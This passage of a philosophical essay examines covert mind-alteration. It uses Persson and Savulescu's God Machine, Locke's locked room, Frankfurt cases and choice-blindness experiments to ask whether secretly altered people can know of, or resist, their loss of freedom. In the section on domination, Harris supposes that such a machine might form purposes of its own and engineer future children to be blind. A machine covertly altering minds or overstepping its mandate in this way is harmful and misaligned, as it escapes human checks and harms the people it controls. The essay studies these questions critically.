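# Covert Mind-Alteration and the Knowledge Needed to Resist It

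## The argument that secretly altered people cannot rebel

Covert alteration is a change that another agent or system makes to someone's beliefs, desires or intentions without telling her and without her noticing. Philosophers have discussed it at length in the debate about moral bioenhancement, the proposal to strengthen people's moral motivation with drugs or other biomedical means. Much of that debate is about freedom, but a related argument starts from what the altered person knows. Someone whose mind is altered in secret may never find out, and if she doesn't, she has no reason to revolt, complain or leave. Her compliance would then not be evidence that she agrees to the arrangement.

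### The God Machine

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2016) describe the best-known imaginary case, a computer called the God Machine. It monitors the mental states of every human being and can modify them within nanoseconds without the subject noticing. It intervenes only to prevent grave wrongs such as murder, torture and rape. When someone is about to decide to commit one, or has just decided, the machine makes her change her mind or forget the whole thing. It leaves petty theft alone because Persson and Savulescu think that interfering with freedom is bad in itself and is justified only if it prevents something worse. They don't expect anyone to build the machine. They use it to examine whether the revulsion most people feel at the idea has any rational basis.

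Savulescu and Persson (2012) had told the story at greater length four years earlier, when they introduced the machine in *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*. In the story, set in 2050, scientists can modify the neurons of human embryos so that each cell signals its activity and responds to light from outside. A worldwide network collects the signals, and a self-teaching computer uses them to read everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions. Once a man has formed the intention to kill and is certain to act on it, the machine changes his intention. He never learns that an outside authority did this. He feels his own aversion to killing an innocent person and attributes it to his moral education.

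People in this story know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. It now rarely does, because the project that built it has also made people so altruistic and fair-minded that they hardly ever choose to do something gravely wrong. Although the machine's existence is public, its alterations are covert, because nobody tells the would-be murderer what it did to him.

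Ordinary moral teaching falls outside the definition, even when it changes a child for life. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), a reply to the God Machine paper, points out that teaching works mostly through language. The teacher must be ready to give reasons that the pupil should accept, and the pupil may reply with better ones. A drug or an implant allows no such exchange. Side effects are harder to classify. Some widely prescribed antidepressants and blood-pressure drugs affect moral behaviour, according to the 2012 paper in Vagena's translation, and a patient might well not notice, but nobody is using the pill to steer her. The argument about rebellion concerns people who live under a controlling system, meaning any person, institution or machine that makes covert alterations or has the power to make them.

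### The argument in seven steps

The argument below is a reconstruction from several authors. The unnoticed alteration and the idea behind step 4 come from the God Machine papers, where Persson and Savulescu hold that a restriction a person is not conscious of plays no part in her deliberation. The step to consent goes beyond what they say.

1. The alteration leaves no sign in her mind that she can notice.
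2. She has no other evidence of it.
3. So she cannot know that anything curtails her freedom.
4. A motive to resist needs some suspicion that something curtails her freedom, and some objection to its doing so.
5. The means to resist need at least one option that the system leaves open.
6. She has neither the motive nor the means.
7. So her failure to resist shows nothing about whether she consents.

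"Resist" here covers rebelling, leaving and asking someone to switch the system off.

Step 7 depends on a principle about evidence that the list doesn't state. A person's silence is evidence that she consents only to the extent that she would have protested if she objected. Suppose a thousand people live under a controlling system, and half of them would be appalled to learn of it while the other half wouldn't mind. If none of them can find out, nobody in either half protests. The lack of protest therefore can't support a defender's claim that the population is content or a critic's claim that some of its members secretly dissent.

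Step 6 is stronger than step 7 requires. Someone who lacks the means to resist, or has no inkling that she might want to, will not resist, and in either case her lack of resistance is a poor guide to what she would agree to. A critic who wants to defend acquiescence as a sign of consent therefore has to show that the person has both motive and means. Refuting the claim that secretly altered people cannot rebel is harder still, because a rebel needs an option that actually works, and a person can sometimes voice an objection without having one.

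There is also a gap between steps 3 and 4. Step 3 rules out only knowledge, but suspicion can be enough to give her a motive. People often act sensibly on suspicion, as when they fit smoke alarms or ask for a second medical opinion. To get from "she cannot know" to "she has no motive", the argument needs the stronger claim that she has no grounds even to suspect. The citizens of 2050 do suspect, so the argument fails for the people in the story that inspired it, unless something else deprives them of a motive.

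### Three things she might know

"She doesn't know" is ambiguous. She might not know that a system with this power exists, that it has altered her, or that she is less free as a result. She could know one of these things without knowing the others, and what we can claim in step 3 depends on which she doesn't know.

The citizens of 2050 know that the God Machine exists, but none of them knows whether it has ever altered her. Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, treats their knowledge that the machine exists as the difference between their world and ours. Young thinks that a person in our world who refrains from murder deserves praise because she knows she could have done otherwise, whereas a citizen of 2050 knows that she could not have.

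General awareness of the machine should also lead people to suspect it in their own case. The man who meant to kill and then "changed his mind" knows that a machine exists to change the minds of people like him, and he has just had exactly the experience it produces. He could conclude instead that his upbringing stopped him at the last moment, and he may even be right to if such changes of heart are common. But the story works only if he is remarkably incurious. The 2016 variant, in which the machine makes a person forget the whole thing, serves the argument better because he then has no change of mind to wonder about.

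Whether she is less free depends partly on what freedom is, and philosophers disagree about that. Sparrow uses the political philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom as non-domination, in which a person is free only if no one else has unchecked power to interfere with her, whether or not they use it. Pettit's example is a slave whose kindly master never gives him an order. The slave is still unfree, because the master could thwart any of his plans at any moment. Sparrow applies this account to the God Machine. The techniques that let it remove a murderous intention would let it remove any other, so everyone within its reach is dominated, including people who would never hurt anyone. If he is right, a citizen of 2050 who knows what the machine can do and that she is within its reach can conclude that she is unfree, even without evidence that it has altered her.

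Persson and Savulescu think the loss of freedom is much smaller. They liken the machine to a social contract whose laws restrict us a little but leave us a great deal of freedom. They also hold that someone who chooses to stay in a room, not knowing that it is locked, stays there freely. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers this reasoning with cases of harm that the victim never discovers. But even Persson and Savulescu accept that people under the machine are not free to commit the wrongs it blocks. So on their view too, anyone who knows of the machine knows of a freedom she lacks. Step 3 is false of a public God Machine on either account. The argument must be limited to a machine whose existence is secret, or to the narrower claim that a person cannot know whether the machine has altered *her*.

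A person can know that she was altered without knowing whether the alteration made her less free. Douglas (2013), in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, compares two interventions. One gives a person a powerful desire to donate to charity, which we might see as a brute desire that restricts her true self. The other reduces the emotional biases that distort her reasoning, or weakens her temptation to act against her own sincere judgement. Douglas uses the second intervention to argue that moral enhancement will not always restrict the freedom to be immoral. A woman who discovered that someone had secretly done this to her might be furious about the secrecy and still find it hard to say what she is now less free to do.

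### Idle and active control

Control is idle when the system could alter a person but has not needed to, and active when it has altered her. The idea of idle control goes back to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Persson and Savulescu repeat a thought experiment modeled on his 1969 paper on moral responsibility. In it, a mechanism in your brain would irresistibly make you decide rightly if you were in the process of deciding wrongly. You decide rightly for your own reasons, so the mechanism never fires. Persson and Savulescu conclude that you deserve the same praise as someone with no such mechanism, even though you were not free to decide wrongly.

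The difference between idle and active control matters for the argument about knowledge. Under idle control, her mind is in exactly the state it would be in if the system did not exist. Step 1 is then true simply because there is no alteration for self-scrutiny to reveal. Under active control, the system has altered her mind, and whether the alteration left a detectable trace depends on how the system works and how good people are at observing themselves.

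The rest of the argument is harder to make when the control is idle, because the system has not yet altered anyone's attitudes. If a woman under idle control learns of the system, her reaction is her own, whether she is indifferent or hates the idea. At most she is ignorant of the system, and a newspaper report could fix that. The same report may not help a woman under active control if the system has altered her readiness to object.

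She can't tell which of the two women she is. A machine that seldom acts has idle control over most of a large population and active control over only a few people, so a sample of its subjects will mostly contain people who acquiesce with unaltered minds. In the 2012 story, some people prize their freedom so highly that they take extra classes to rid themselves of bad intentions, which keeps the machine idle for them. The story describes them as completely free, but Young doubts that they are, since the machine still closes off the alternative while it runs.

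### Altering an attitude and altering the judge

The God Machine usually changes one attitude at a time. It removes an intention to kill and leaves the person's memories, other beliefs and powers of reasoning as they were. She can use these to compare a new attitude with her old ones, ask where it came from, and find that she has no good answer. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) objects that techniques aimed at attitudes bypass a person's reasoning, even when she has agreed to them, and leave her a passive recipient. That bypass could help her detect an alteration, because the new attitude may lack the reasons that her other attitudes have.

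Now suppose that the system alters the faculties she would use to judge the change: her sense of what counts as odd, her memory of what she used to think, her standards for evidence, or her dislike of interference. She can still examine herself as carefully as before, but finding nothing wrong is very weak evidence that she is unaltered, because she is relying on faculties the system has changed. Forgetting is partly an example of this. When the machine of 2016 makes someone forget her plan, it changes a single memory, but that memory is also the record she could have checked her present state against.

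If the system changes only one attitude, step 1 depends on her not noticing the mismatch. Changing her judging faculties makes step 1 much safer. It can also remove the objection that step 4 requires, so that she wouldn't rebel even if someone proved to her that the system had altered her. Such a system could prevent rebellion more easily than the God Machine, which must leave people able to resent it because resentment is not a grave wrong.

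### Where the steps are open to dispute

One objection to Step 1 is that it may not be possible to remove an intention without changing anything else. Young questions whether the God Machine is intelligible, given standard views about how beliefs, desires and intentions fit together. If the machine deletes the intention to kill but leaves the hatred and the belief that killing would satisfy it, the person still wants to kill but doesn't intend to, and she might find that strange. If it deletes the hatred as well, it has changed much more of her than the intention it was supposed to remove.

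Other people may have evidence that she lacks, which casts doubt on step 2. Young considers an assailant whom the machine stops only at the point of confrontation. The intended victim would presumably learn that this man wanted to murder him. The machine's effects may also be visible across society. In Vagena's translation of the story, murders of innocent people cease and the prisons close. A citizen can infer from this that something has changed, but not whether the machine has altered her, and the population's moral training could also explain the change.

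Step 3 is contested because it rests on an account of freedom. Step 4 is contested because a person might dislike secret interference in general without suspecting any particular instance of it. Step 5 is close to a definition, so the dispute is over whether a given system leaves an option open. The God Machine papers differ on this. The 2012 version lets children disconnect when they grow up, while the 2016 version would stop an elected assembly from changing some of the machine's rules. All of these doubts also apply to step 6.

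A defender of the machine can accept step 7 and look for consent in something other than people's behaviour under control. Savulescu and Persson suggest that people might connect themselves to the machine voluntarily, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before the Sirens could affect him. He consented by giving the order beforehand, so nobody needed to infer his consent from his behaviour once the singing had started.

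## Whether an unnoticed restriction makes a person less free

If covert alteration leaves a person as free as she was before, she cannot know that it curtails her freedom, because the claim is false. This is no more worrying than her being unable to know that Paris is in Spain. Step 3 of the argument matters only if she has lost some freedom and cannot find that out. Philosophers disagree about whether she has lost any, and what she would need to discover depends on what kind of loss it is.

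### Locke's locked room

John Locke describes an unnoticed restriction in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in. The man wakes with a person he has longed to see, and he gladly stays. Locke thinks the man stays voluntarily but "has not freedom to be gone".

These verdicts are compatible because Locke means different things by "voluntary" and "free". On the reading in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom*, an act is voluntary if the person's willing it causes it. The man's wish to stay can cause him to stay even though the lock does too. A person is free with respect to an action if she has both the power to do it if she wills to do it and the power to refrain if she wills to refrain. The man in the room has the power to stay but not the power to leave.

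Locke's definition of freedom doesn't depend on what the man believes. He is unfree while he chats happily to his friend in the locked room, and he would be no less free if he had heard the key turn. So on Locke's account, an unnoticed restriction does make a person less free, and the man could discover the restriction by trying the door.

The definition works less well for restrictions on the will itself. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, explains the difference with Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*, in which a violent young man called Alex undergoes aversion therapy. He can then still begin to form the intention to attack someone, but nausea stops him from carrying it out. Pugh says that this therapy restricts Alex's freedom of action, while a revised technique that altered his emotions so that he never decided to attack anyone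 would restrict his freedom of choice.

If the God Machine lets a man decide to kill and then reverses the decision, he is in much the same position as someone who gets up to leave and finds the door locked. If it prevents the decision, he never wills to kill, though perhaps he could have done it if he had. Locke's definition, read strictly, would then count him as free to kill, which is absurd. We have to add that he must be able to will the act.

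### Whether she stays freely

*Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (Diéguez and Véliz, 2017) retells Frankfurt's original example of idle control. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Black wants him to do it, and arranges to manipulate him secretly if he hesitates. Jones never hesitates, and he shoots Smith of his own accord. He couldn't have done otherwise, yet he seems fully responsible. Frankfurt concluded that moral responsibility doesn't require the ability to act otherwise.

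Persson and Savulescu apply the same reasoning to the locked room, which Harris had compared to their idle brain mechanism. They agree with him that a person who doesn't know the door is locked is not free to leave, but they think she stays freely. She believes she could leave, considers it and decides against it. The lock has no influence on her deliberation because she isn't conscious of it. Her state of mind could be exactly the same in an unlocked room, and they argue that if she would stay freely there, she also stays freely in the locked room.

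Persson and Savulescu also offer a variant in which she has no belief about the door. She could check it, but she doesn't bother because she wants to stay anyway. She freely refrains from checking, so they infer that she also stays freely. They find it peculiar that whether she stays freely could depend on a fact she freely refrains from finding out.

I don't think the variant adds much, since many things depend on facts that people freely choose not to find out. If a man leaves a letter from the hospital unopened, his choice doesn't affect whether he is ill. The variant does show that the lock doesn't explain why she stayed, because she would have stayed anyway, but the original version of the room already showed that.

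The locked-room example is also a poor guide to the God Machine, because a person in the room can easily check whether the door opens. To test whether the machine would stop her from killing, a citizen would have to start deciding to kill someone, and the machine might then make her forget that she had. She can't be said to have freely chosen not to check, since she had no easy way to do so.

### Harris's three losses

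Harris replies with cases in which people lose something without ever finding out. In one, someone has secretly cancelled your passport. You aren't planning a trip, but you are proud of the passport and reassured by the freedom it gives you. That freedom is now an illusion, since border control would turn you back. Harris thinks it would be odd to say that you were unharmed as long as you never travelled or found out.

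Some seriously ill people hoard painkillers so that they have a lethal dose if they need it. Suppose the God Machine swaps a patient's tablets for sugar pills, and she dies of her illness without trying to take them. This case is harder for Persson and Savulescu than the locked room, where the man would have made the same choice if he had known about the lock. The patient may have made many decisions assuming that she could end her life if she needed to. She might have turned down a hospice place or put off a conversation with her doctor. She already believed the pills would work, and the machine made that belief false while she went on relying on it.

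Finally, the machine erases Harris's ability to speak Italian while he sleeps. He asks whether he would be wronged only when he tried to speak it and failed, and not at all if he died before trying. This case is the closest to covert alteration because the machine has changed something in his mind, but he would easily notice the loss once he tried to speak Italian.

Harris thinks that his opponents must believe people have a capacity only while they are exercising it. That seems unfair. Persson and Savulescu say that the person in the locked room is not free to leave, and they could say the same about the traveller with the cancelled passport. They also regard the God Machine's interference with freedom as bad in itself, although its subjects don't notice it. Still, the cases show that a person can lose a freedom she cares about while everything seems the same to her, and the argument about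 knowledge depends on that being possible.

### Acting freely and having an option

The two sides are partly addressing different questions. Persson and Savulescu are mainly interested in whether a person does what she does freely, while Harris is mainly interested in which options she has. Someone can act freely even when she has no other option. Locke's verdict on the room, which Harris quotes against Persson and Savulescu, therefore doesn't count against their view. They agree that the man can't leave, but they don't think it follows that he stays unfreely.

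There is also a real disagreement. In his book *How to be Good*, Harris argues that anyone who follows Frankfurt must give up the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu reconstruct his argument like this:

1. If "ought" implies "can", determinism is false.
2. If determinism is false, moral obligation and responsibility require the ability to act otherwise.
3. So if "ought" implies "can", they require the ability to act otherwise.

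Frankfurt denies that they require it, so he would have to reject the principle. Persson and Savulescu reply that Harris isn't entitled to the first premise, because he says elsewhere that free will is probably compatible with determinism. They also deny that their view commits them to saying that someone ought to do what she can't. Perhaps she ought to stay in the room, which she can do even though she can't do anything else.

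Pugh suggests a reason why Harris won't separate free choice from having options. On Pugh's reading, Harris thinks that a person is morally responsible only if her choices make a difference to the world. Under the God Machine, the intended victim survives whether or not the would-be killer changes her mind. Pugh points out that a weaker condition might be enough, namely that she had some control over whether she or the machine was the author of the outcome. That seems right to me when the machine's control is idle. A woman who spares her enemy out of pity has spared him herself, even if the machine would have stopped her from killing him.

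The argument about knowledge applies to idle control only if the argument is about options. An idle system doesn't make a person act less freely, so she has no loss of that kind to know about. But she does lack the option of committing the wrongs the system would block, and she may not know this.

### Losing an option that nobody should want

Perhaps some options are so bad that losing them doesn't reduce freedom. Diéguez and Véliz imagine Jane, who has one dollar to spend in a shop with ninety-nine items and buys chocolate. In another world the shop also stocks rat poison, which she has no use for, and she buys the same chocolate. They think it would be absurd to call her less free without the poison. As long as she has enough acceptable options, her freedom is untouched. If murder is like the rat poison, then someone who loses only the option of murder is no less free.

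I find this convincing as a claim about Jane's free will, which is what Diéguez and Véliz mean to discuss, but less convincing as a claim about what she is free to do. She would want the poison if she found rats in her kitchen. A lethal dose of painkillers is also toxic, but the patient in Harris's example may value it more than anything else she owns. Somebody has to decide which options are bad enough not to count. If the controlling system decides, its subjects may lose options they would have wanted to keep.

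Diéguez and Véliz also argue that moral enhancement could give people new options to replace the ones they lose. A woman in a feud might think she can only leave the city or kill her rival. If she were less angry and afraid, she might realise that she could persuade her rival or make amends. But this depends on the enhancement helping her see her situation more clearly. The God Machine removes her intention to kill without necessarily helping her think of anything better.

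If they are right about bad options, step 3 can be true for a trivial reason. A woman who has lost only the option of murder is not less free, so she can't know that she is less free. She could know that only if she found out that the system had also taken away an option worth having.

### Domination and the comparison with law

Sparrow thinks freedom depends on who has power over whom, as well as on which options a person has. He argues that the God Machine dominates even people it never interferes with, and so removes their freedom altogether. He makes an exception for people who alter themselves, because he thinks self-alteration is at worst the tyranny of an earlier self over a later one.

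One way to test this is to compare the machine with law. The state also has power over people who never break its laws, and most of us don't think this makes them unfree. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker and colleagues, 2014), a review of the debate, quotes Savulescu and Persson's earlier remark that we are not free to commit serious crimes even now, because the law prohibits them. Harris compares living under the machine to selling yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that the laws of a decent state don't make slaves of us, because they leave us so much freedom. They accept that the machine goes further than law. People can break a law and risk punishment, but they can't do what the machine prevents.

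This doesn't answer Sparrow, because Pettit doesn't think all law dominates. On his account, the state can interfere with people without dominating them if they can contest what it does and force it to take account of their interests. So even a machine that blocked only one kind of act would dominate everyone if nobody could stop it from blocking others. The comparison with law therefore helps Persson and Savulescu only if people can hold the machine in check. Harris doubts they could, and asks who would review it.

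Sparrow's argument has a gap, though. If freedom is a relation between persons, it isn't obvious that a computer can dominate anyone. If its rules were fixed forever and nobody could change them, it might be more like a mountain range blocking your way than a slave-owner. Domination requires someone who can put the computer's techniques to other uses. That could be the programmers, a government, or the machine itself, if it has purposes of its own. Harris expects that it would, because he thinks a real God Machine would have to think for itself. It might convince itself that the pleasures of the eye and the flesh lead people into temptation, and engineer all future children to be blind and incapable of sexual pleasure.

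I also think "altogether" is too strong. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, and a machine that people could partly restrain would dominate them less than one they couldn't restrain at all.

To know that she is unfree, a woman must know that the machine exists, that she is within its reach, and that nobody can effectively check it. She needn't find out anything about her own mind. If the system is secret, she may be dominated all her life without knowing it.

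### When she approves of the desire she was given

Suppose the door of Locke's room is unlocked, but somebody has secretly made the man want to stay. Or suppose a woman has planned for years to emigrate, and a controlling system replaces her wish to leave with a wish to stay. She is content, the borders are open, and she can afford a ticket. Is she less free than she was?

Frankfurt's account of free action suggests that the woman might not be less free. On this account, which Pugh describes as hierarchical, a person acts freely if she acts on a desire that she wants to be moved by. An unwilling drug addict doesn't meet this condition, because he wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. If the system has changed only the woman's wish to leave, she may be in a similar position, staying at home but wishing she still had her old ambition. But if it has also changed what she wants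 to want, she approves of her wish to stay, and on Frankfurt's account she stays freely.

This means a more thorough alteration can leave her freer than a clumsy one, which many people will see as a reason to reject the account. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result. He thought that if a person identifies with her desires, it doesn't matter how she came to have them. His view has some plausibility, since none of us chose the upbringing that gave us our first values, and we don't usually think this makes us unfree.

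If Frankfurt is right, the woman can tell whether she is acting freely by looking only at her present attitudes. As long as she is content, she has lost no freedom. Strangely, telling her the truth could make her less free. She might be horrified and want to be rid of her wish to stay, yet find that it still governs what she does, which would make her like the unwilling addict.

Philosophers often group Gerald Dworkin with Frankfurt, because he also explained autonomy in terms of people's endorsement of their own motives. But Dworkin added a requirement of "procedural independence", which rules out endorsement that results from manipulation or deception. The contented woman doesn't meet this requirement if the system produced her approval. To know whether she meets it, she would have to find out where her approval came from.

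### How she came to have the desire

Other philosophers think that the history of a desire matters even if the person fully approves of it. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works extremely long hours because she values philosophy above almost everything else, and she came to hold this value in an ordinary way. Beth has other interests until brainwashers secretly give her values like Ann's. The two women now have the same commitments and are equally happy with them, but Mele thinks that only Ann is autonomous in living this way.

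On Mele's account, Beth's new values are not authentically hers because the brainwashing bypassed her control over her own mental life. Pugh calls this kind of condition objective because it doesn't depend on whether she minds. The woman who no longer wants to emigrate is therefore less free, even if she wouldn't mind when she learned what had happened. She can't know that she is less free until she learns what caused her wish to stay.

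John Christman gives more weight to what the person herself would think. In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), he asks whether she would have resisted the development of a desire if she had paid attention to that process. Her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception and inhibiting influences. So she would have to find out how she came to have the desire, and then judge how she would have reacted at the time.

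It isn't clear whether we should ask how the woman would have reacted before the change or after it. When she was planning to emigrate, she would have fought it. Now she may honestly say that she wouldn't have minded, though perhaps only because of what the system did to her. Christman's conditions rule out some such answers. But a system might change what she cares about and leave her ability to reflect intact, and she could then reflect carefully and still give an answer that suited the system.

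Pugh also distinguishes two kinds of account of inauthentic desire. On the first, any cause that bypasses a person's reason can make her desire inauthentic, while on the second, another agent must have controlled the desire. Suppose that a brain disorder had made the woman content to stay. She could still be less free on the first kind of account, but not on the second, because no other agent controlled her desire. If the second is right, then to know that she is less free she has to learn that someone caused her wish to stay, not just that it has an abnormal cause.

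Even Diéguez and Véliz, who defend moral enhancement, accept that it could limit or nullify a person's autonomy if she didn't agree to it or if it bypassed her capacity for reason. They say this is clearest in her first action afterwards, before she has had time to reflect on her new outlook. A woman covertly altered ten years ago has had plenty of time, but she hasn't known that there was anything in particular to reflect on, which weakens any defence of covert alteration that relies on the time she has had.

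Diéguez and Véliz don't think that bypassing reason always reduces freedom. They cite a 2015 experiment by Sellaro and colleagues in which electrical stimulation of the medial prefrontal cortex reduced 60 Dutch students' bias against Moroccan names. Nobody had argued the students out of their prejudices, but Diéguez and Véliz think the stimulation gave them more control over their reactions. If so, we need to know how an intervention affected a person's ability to respond to reasons, as well as how it worked. However, the students were taking part in an experiment, so this isn't evidence that doing the same to people in secret would leave them as free as before.

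Historical accounts must also address the many ordinary influences that people don't notice. Pugh gives the example of a naval correctional unit that for a time painted its holding cells Baker-Miller pink, after studies suggested that the colour reduced aggression. Violent confrontations became less common. If the paint was responsible, the prisoners became calmer without considering any reasons, and other people had chosen the colour for that purpose. Pugh argues that critics of moral enhancement must either accept that the prisoners were less free or explain why the paint is different from a drug.

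One explanation, which Pugh takes from Bublitz and Merkel without assessing it, is that people have most control over influences they can perceive. A prisoner can see that his cell is pink, even if he doesn't know how the colour affects him. The woman who stopped wanting to emigrate cannot perceive what influenced her, so without outside help she can only examine her own memories and attitudes for signs of change.

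## What an altered person can notice from the inside

Step 1 of the argument is that a covert alteration leaves no sign in a person's mind that she can notice. This can be true even if she knows her own mind well, because she can know exactly what she believes and wants today and have no idea that some of it is new.

### Knowing what she wants today

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), the philosopher Gareth Evans observed that people answer questions about their own beliefs by thinking about the world. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and governments, just as you would if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching your mind for a belief. Philosophers call this the transparency account of self-knowledge, because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world.

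Alex Byrne turns the idea into a rule in *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018): if p, believe that you believe that p. The rule is very safe because you can only follow it by concluding that p is true, which means you believe it. Your report that you believe p is then correct even if p is false. Byrne has a similar rule for desires, in which someone who finds that an action is a desirable option concludes that she wants to do it. He accepts that this rule can fail, since people sometimes see that a walk would be good for them and still don't want to take one.

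Richard Moran explains the same phenomenon differently in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001). He thinks that a person who asks herself whether she believes something is often making up her mind about it. She can speak for her attitude because it depends on her reasons. By contrast, a patient who believes only on her analyst's word that she resents her brother may be right, but she has learned of her resentment as she might learn of a stranger's.

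People can tell what they want now without recalling what they wanted before. Suppose that Marta, the woman from the earlier example, is a nurse who planned to move to Norway until a controlling system replaced her wish to emigrate with a wish to stay. If you ask her whether she wants to stay, she thinks about her home and friends, finds the prospect attractive, and correctly says yes. A week ago, she would have used the same method and correctly said no. The method would still give correct answers if the system changed her mind every night.

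### Noticing that it has changed

To find out that she has changed, Marta must compare what she wants now with what she wanted before. If she thinks about Norway, she learns only what she wants now, and if she is careless she may mistake that for a memory and decide that she never really wanted to go. To learn what she wanted before, she has to remember wanting to leave, and the system may have altered that memory too.

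Philosophers of mind have argued about a stranger case, called slow switching, in which even a perfect memory doesn't help a person notice the change. The case uses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical composition. Suppose someone secretly moves a sleeping woman there. Tyler Burge holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. On his view, her thoughts about "water" at first still concern the liquid she grew up with, but after years of drinking the local liquid they concern that instead, and she feels no difference.

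In *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988), Burge argues that she still knows what she is thinking. Her judgement "I am thinking that water is wet" contains the thought it is about. Whichever liquid the contained thought concerns, the whole judgement concerns it too, so she can't get it wrong. Paul Boghossian replied in *Content and Self-Knowledge* (1989) with an argument about memory:

1. If she has forgotten nothing, she knows today whatever she knew yesterday.
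2. If someone tells her today that a switch may have happened, she can't say which liquid she was thinking about yesterday.
3. She has forgotten nothing.
4. So she didn't know yesterday which liquid she was thinking about.

Burge answered in *Memory and Self-Knowledge* (1998) that memory can preserve yesterday's thought, including which liquid it was about, even if she can't distinguish that thought from the alternatives. If he is right, she still knows what she thought even though she can't rule out a switch.

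Both philosophers accept that she can't discover the switch by reflection. They disagree about whether this also threatens her knowledge of her present thoughts. If Burge is right, she can know her present thoughts accurately and still have no way of noticing the change from the inside, so step 1 could be true of people who know their own minds very well.

Marta is better placed than the woman on Twin Earth, though. That woman says "water is wet" before and after the switch, so her memory contains nothing that conflicts with what she says now. Marta used to say she wanted to leave, and now she says she wants to stay. She can notice the change just by remembering what she used to say, if the system hasn't altered that memory. She can also easily tell wanting to stay from wanting to leave, so Boghossian's worry about present thoughts doesn't apply to her.

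### When the system alters one desire

Suppose the system replaces Marta's desire overnight and changes nothing else. She still believes that Norwegian hospitals pay better and that she would see more of her sister, who lives in Bergen. She still speaks the Norwegian she spent four winters learning, and she remembers turning down a promotion because she was leaving. In the evening she starts looking at flats in Bergen out of habit and then realises that she doesn't want one.

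Byrne's rule for desires now gives her the wrong answer. When she asks herself whether moving is a desirable option, everything she believes suggests that it is, so the rule leads her to conclude that she wants to go when she doesn't. Like Moran's patient, she has to work out what she wants from evidence about herself, such as the application form she keeps putting off. Changing a single desire can therefore spoil her ordinary self-knowledge, and she may well notice that something is wrong.

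Marta will probably conclude that she has cold feet. People often lose interest in plans they have had for years, and may find the loss just as puzzling. So she notices a clash, and may notice that she has changed, but has no particular reason to think that somebody changed her. Strictly, step 1 is false of her, because the alteration has left a sign. A defender of step 1 could claim instead that she can't recognise the sign as evidence of alteration, which is plausible at least while the system stays secret.

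### When it also alters her reasons and memories

A more careful system would also change her beliefs and memories. Marta now thinks high rents in Bergen would swallow the extra pay, and that her sister will soon move home. She remembers the plan as something she used to talk about after a bad shift, and thinks she refused the promotion because of the hours. If you ask whether she wants to go, she says no and gives sensible reasons. Byrne's rule works again, and by Moran's standard she can speak for her attitude, since it fits the reasons she has.

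But the new beliefs and memories must fit the old ones. The system could explain why she learned Norwegian by giving her a memory of learning it to talk to her sister's children, but then she mustn't remember that the children speak English, or that she started classes before they were born. Her next phone call with her sister may contradict her belief about her sister's plans, even if nobody ever shows her a diary. Each false memory needs others to support it, so the system must either keep altering her memories or leave a gap somewhere.

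The gap matters only if Marta would notice it. She might instead fill it with an explanation that seems right to her. Psychologists have tested how readily people do this.

### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then slid the chosen photograph over and asked participants to explain their choice. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a card trick to swap the photographs secretly, so participants were looking at the face they had rejected.

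Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13 per cent. The figure was no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers counted everything participants said later. The similarity of the two faces made no difference. Even with dissimilar faces and unlimited time, participants caught no more than 27 per cent of the swaps on the spot. Johansson and colleagues named this failure choice blindness.

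When explaining their choices, some participants praised features that only the wrong face had, such as a woman's dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. A few explanations fit the original choice, as when someone said she liked the woman's smile while holding a picture of a solemn face. So a trace of the first decision sometimes remained even when the participant didn't report a swap.

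Choice blindness affects moral opinions as well as judgements of faces. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), by Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, describes a survey in which 160 people rated their agreement with moral statements on a trick form. When participants turned back to the first page, two statements had changed to their opposites, while the ratings stayed the same. Someone who had supported government surveillance of email now appeared to oppose it. Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69 per cent of them missed at least one of the two. Many then argued for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

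In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Johansson and others also tried the method on voters during a close Swedish election. They altered voters' answers to policy questions so that supporters of one coalition seemed to agree with the other. Participants detected at most 22 per cent of the altered answers, and 92 per cent of participants accepted the resulting false summary of their politics.

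These results make Marta's situation look worse. The participants were remembering a choice from moments earlier, and nobody had altered their minds, but most of them still didn't object. However, swapping a card falsifies the evidence of a choice without necessarily changing the preference behind it. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that, among the explanations given by people who missed a swap, 62 per cent kept to the person's original preferences and only 20 per cent implied a significant change. Most of these people had kept their preferences, even though they failed to notice that the record of their choice was false.

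### Noticing without saying so

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many participants in such experiments do notice the swap, and that a participant who says nothing may have noticed and kept quiet. The researchers ran a computerised version with 41 people, who chose the more beautiful of two colour photographs. On eight trials the computer displayed the rejected photograph and the participant had to explain why she had chosen it. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the swaps at the time. When the researchers later told them about the manipulation and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 83 per cent of the swaps they had not objected to.

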